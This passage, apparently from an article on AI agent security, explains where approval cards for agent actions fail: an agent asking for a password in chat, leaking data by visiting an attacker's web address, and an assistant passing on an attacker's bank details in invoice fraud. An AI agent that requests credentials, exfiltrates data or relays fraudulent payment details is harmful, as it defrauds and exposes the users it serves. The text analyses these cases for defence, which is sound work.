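When Nora's agent asks for her calendar password in the chat, it has only written a message. No action is pending, so the gateway has nothing to build an approval card from and the browser has no form to inspect. Even a truthful approval screen that is working correctly won't appear.

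The approval card might appear later, once the user has typed her password. If the agent tried to email the password to the commenter, the card could show her the recipient and the text of the message, and she could still refuse. This works only if the gateway requires approval for sending the email. Many systems let an agent open web pages without asking, and Irshad and colleagues warn that their card can't stop an agent from leaking information by visiting an attacker's address.

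The approval screen doesn't help if users do the dangerous part themselves, for example by clicking the link in a false security alert and signing in on the page it opens, or by calling a fake support line, because they aren't acting through the agent.

Irshad and colleagues also say their card can't protect a user who has been persuaded to order the harmful action herself. In the invoice fraud OWASP describes, the assistant presents the attacker's bank details as the supplier's. If the user then tells the assistant to pay that account, the approval screen will show the account number she expects.
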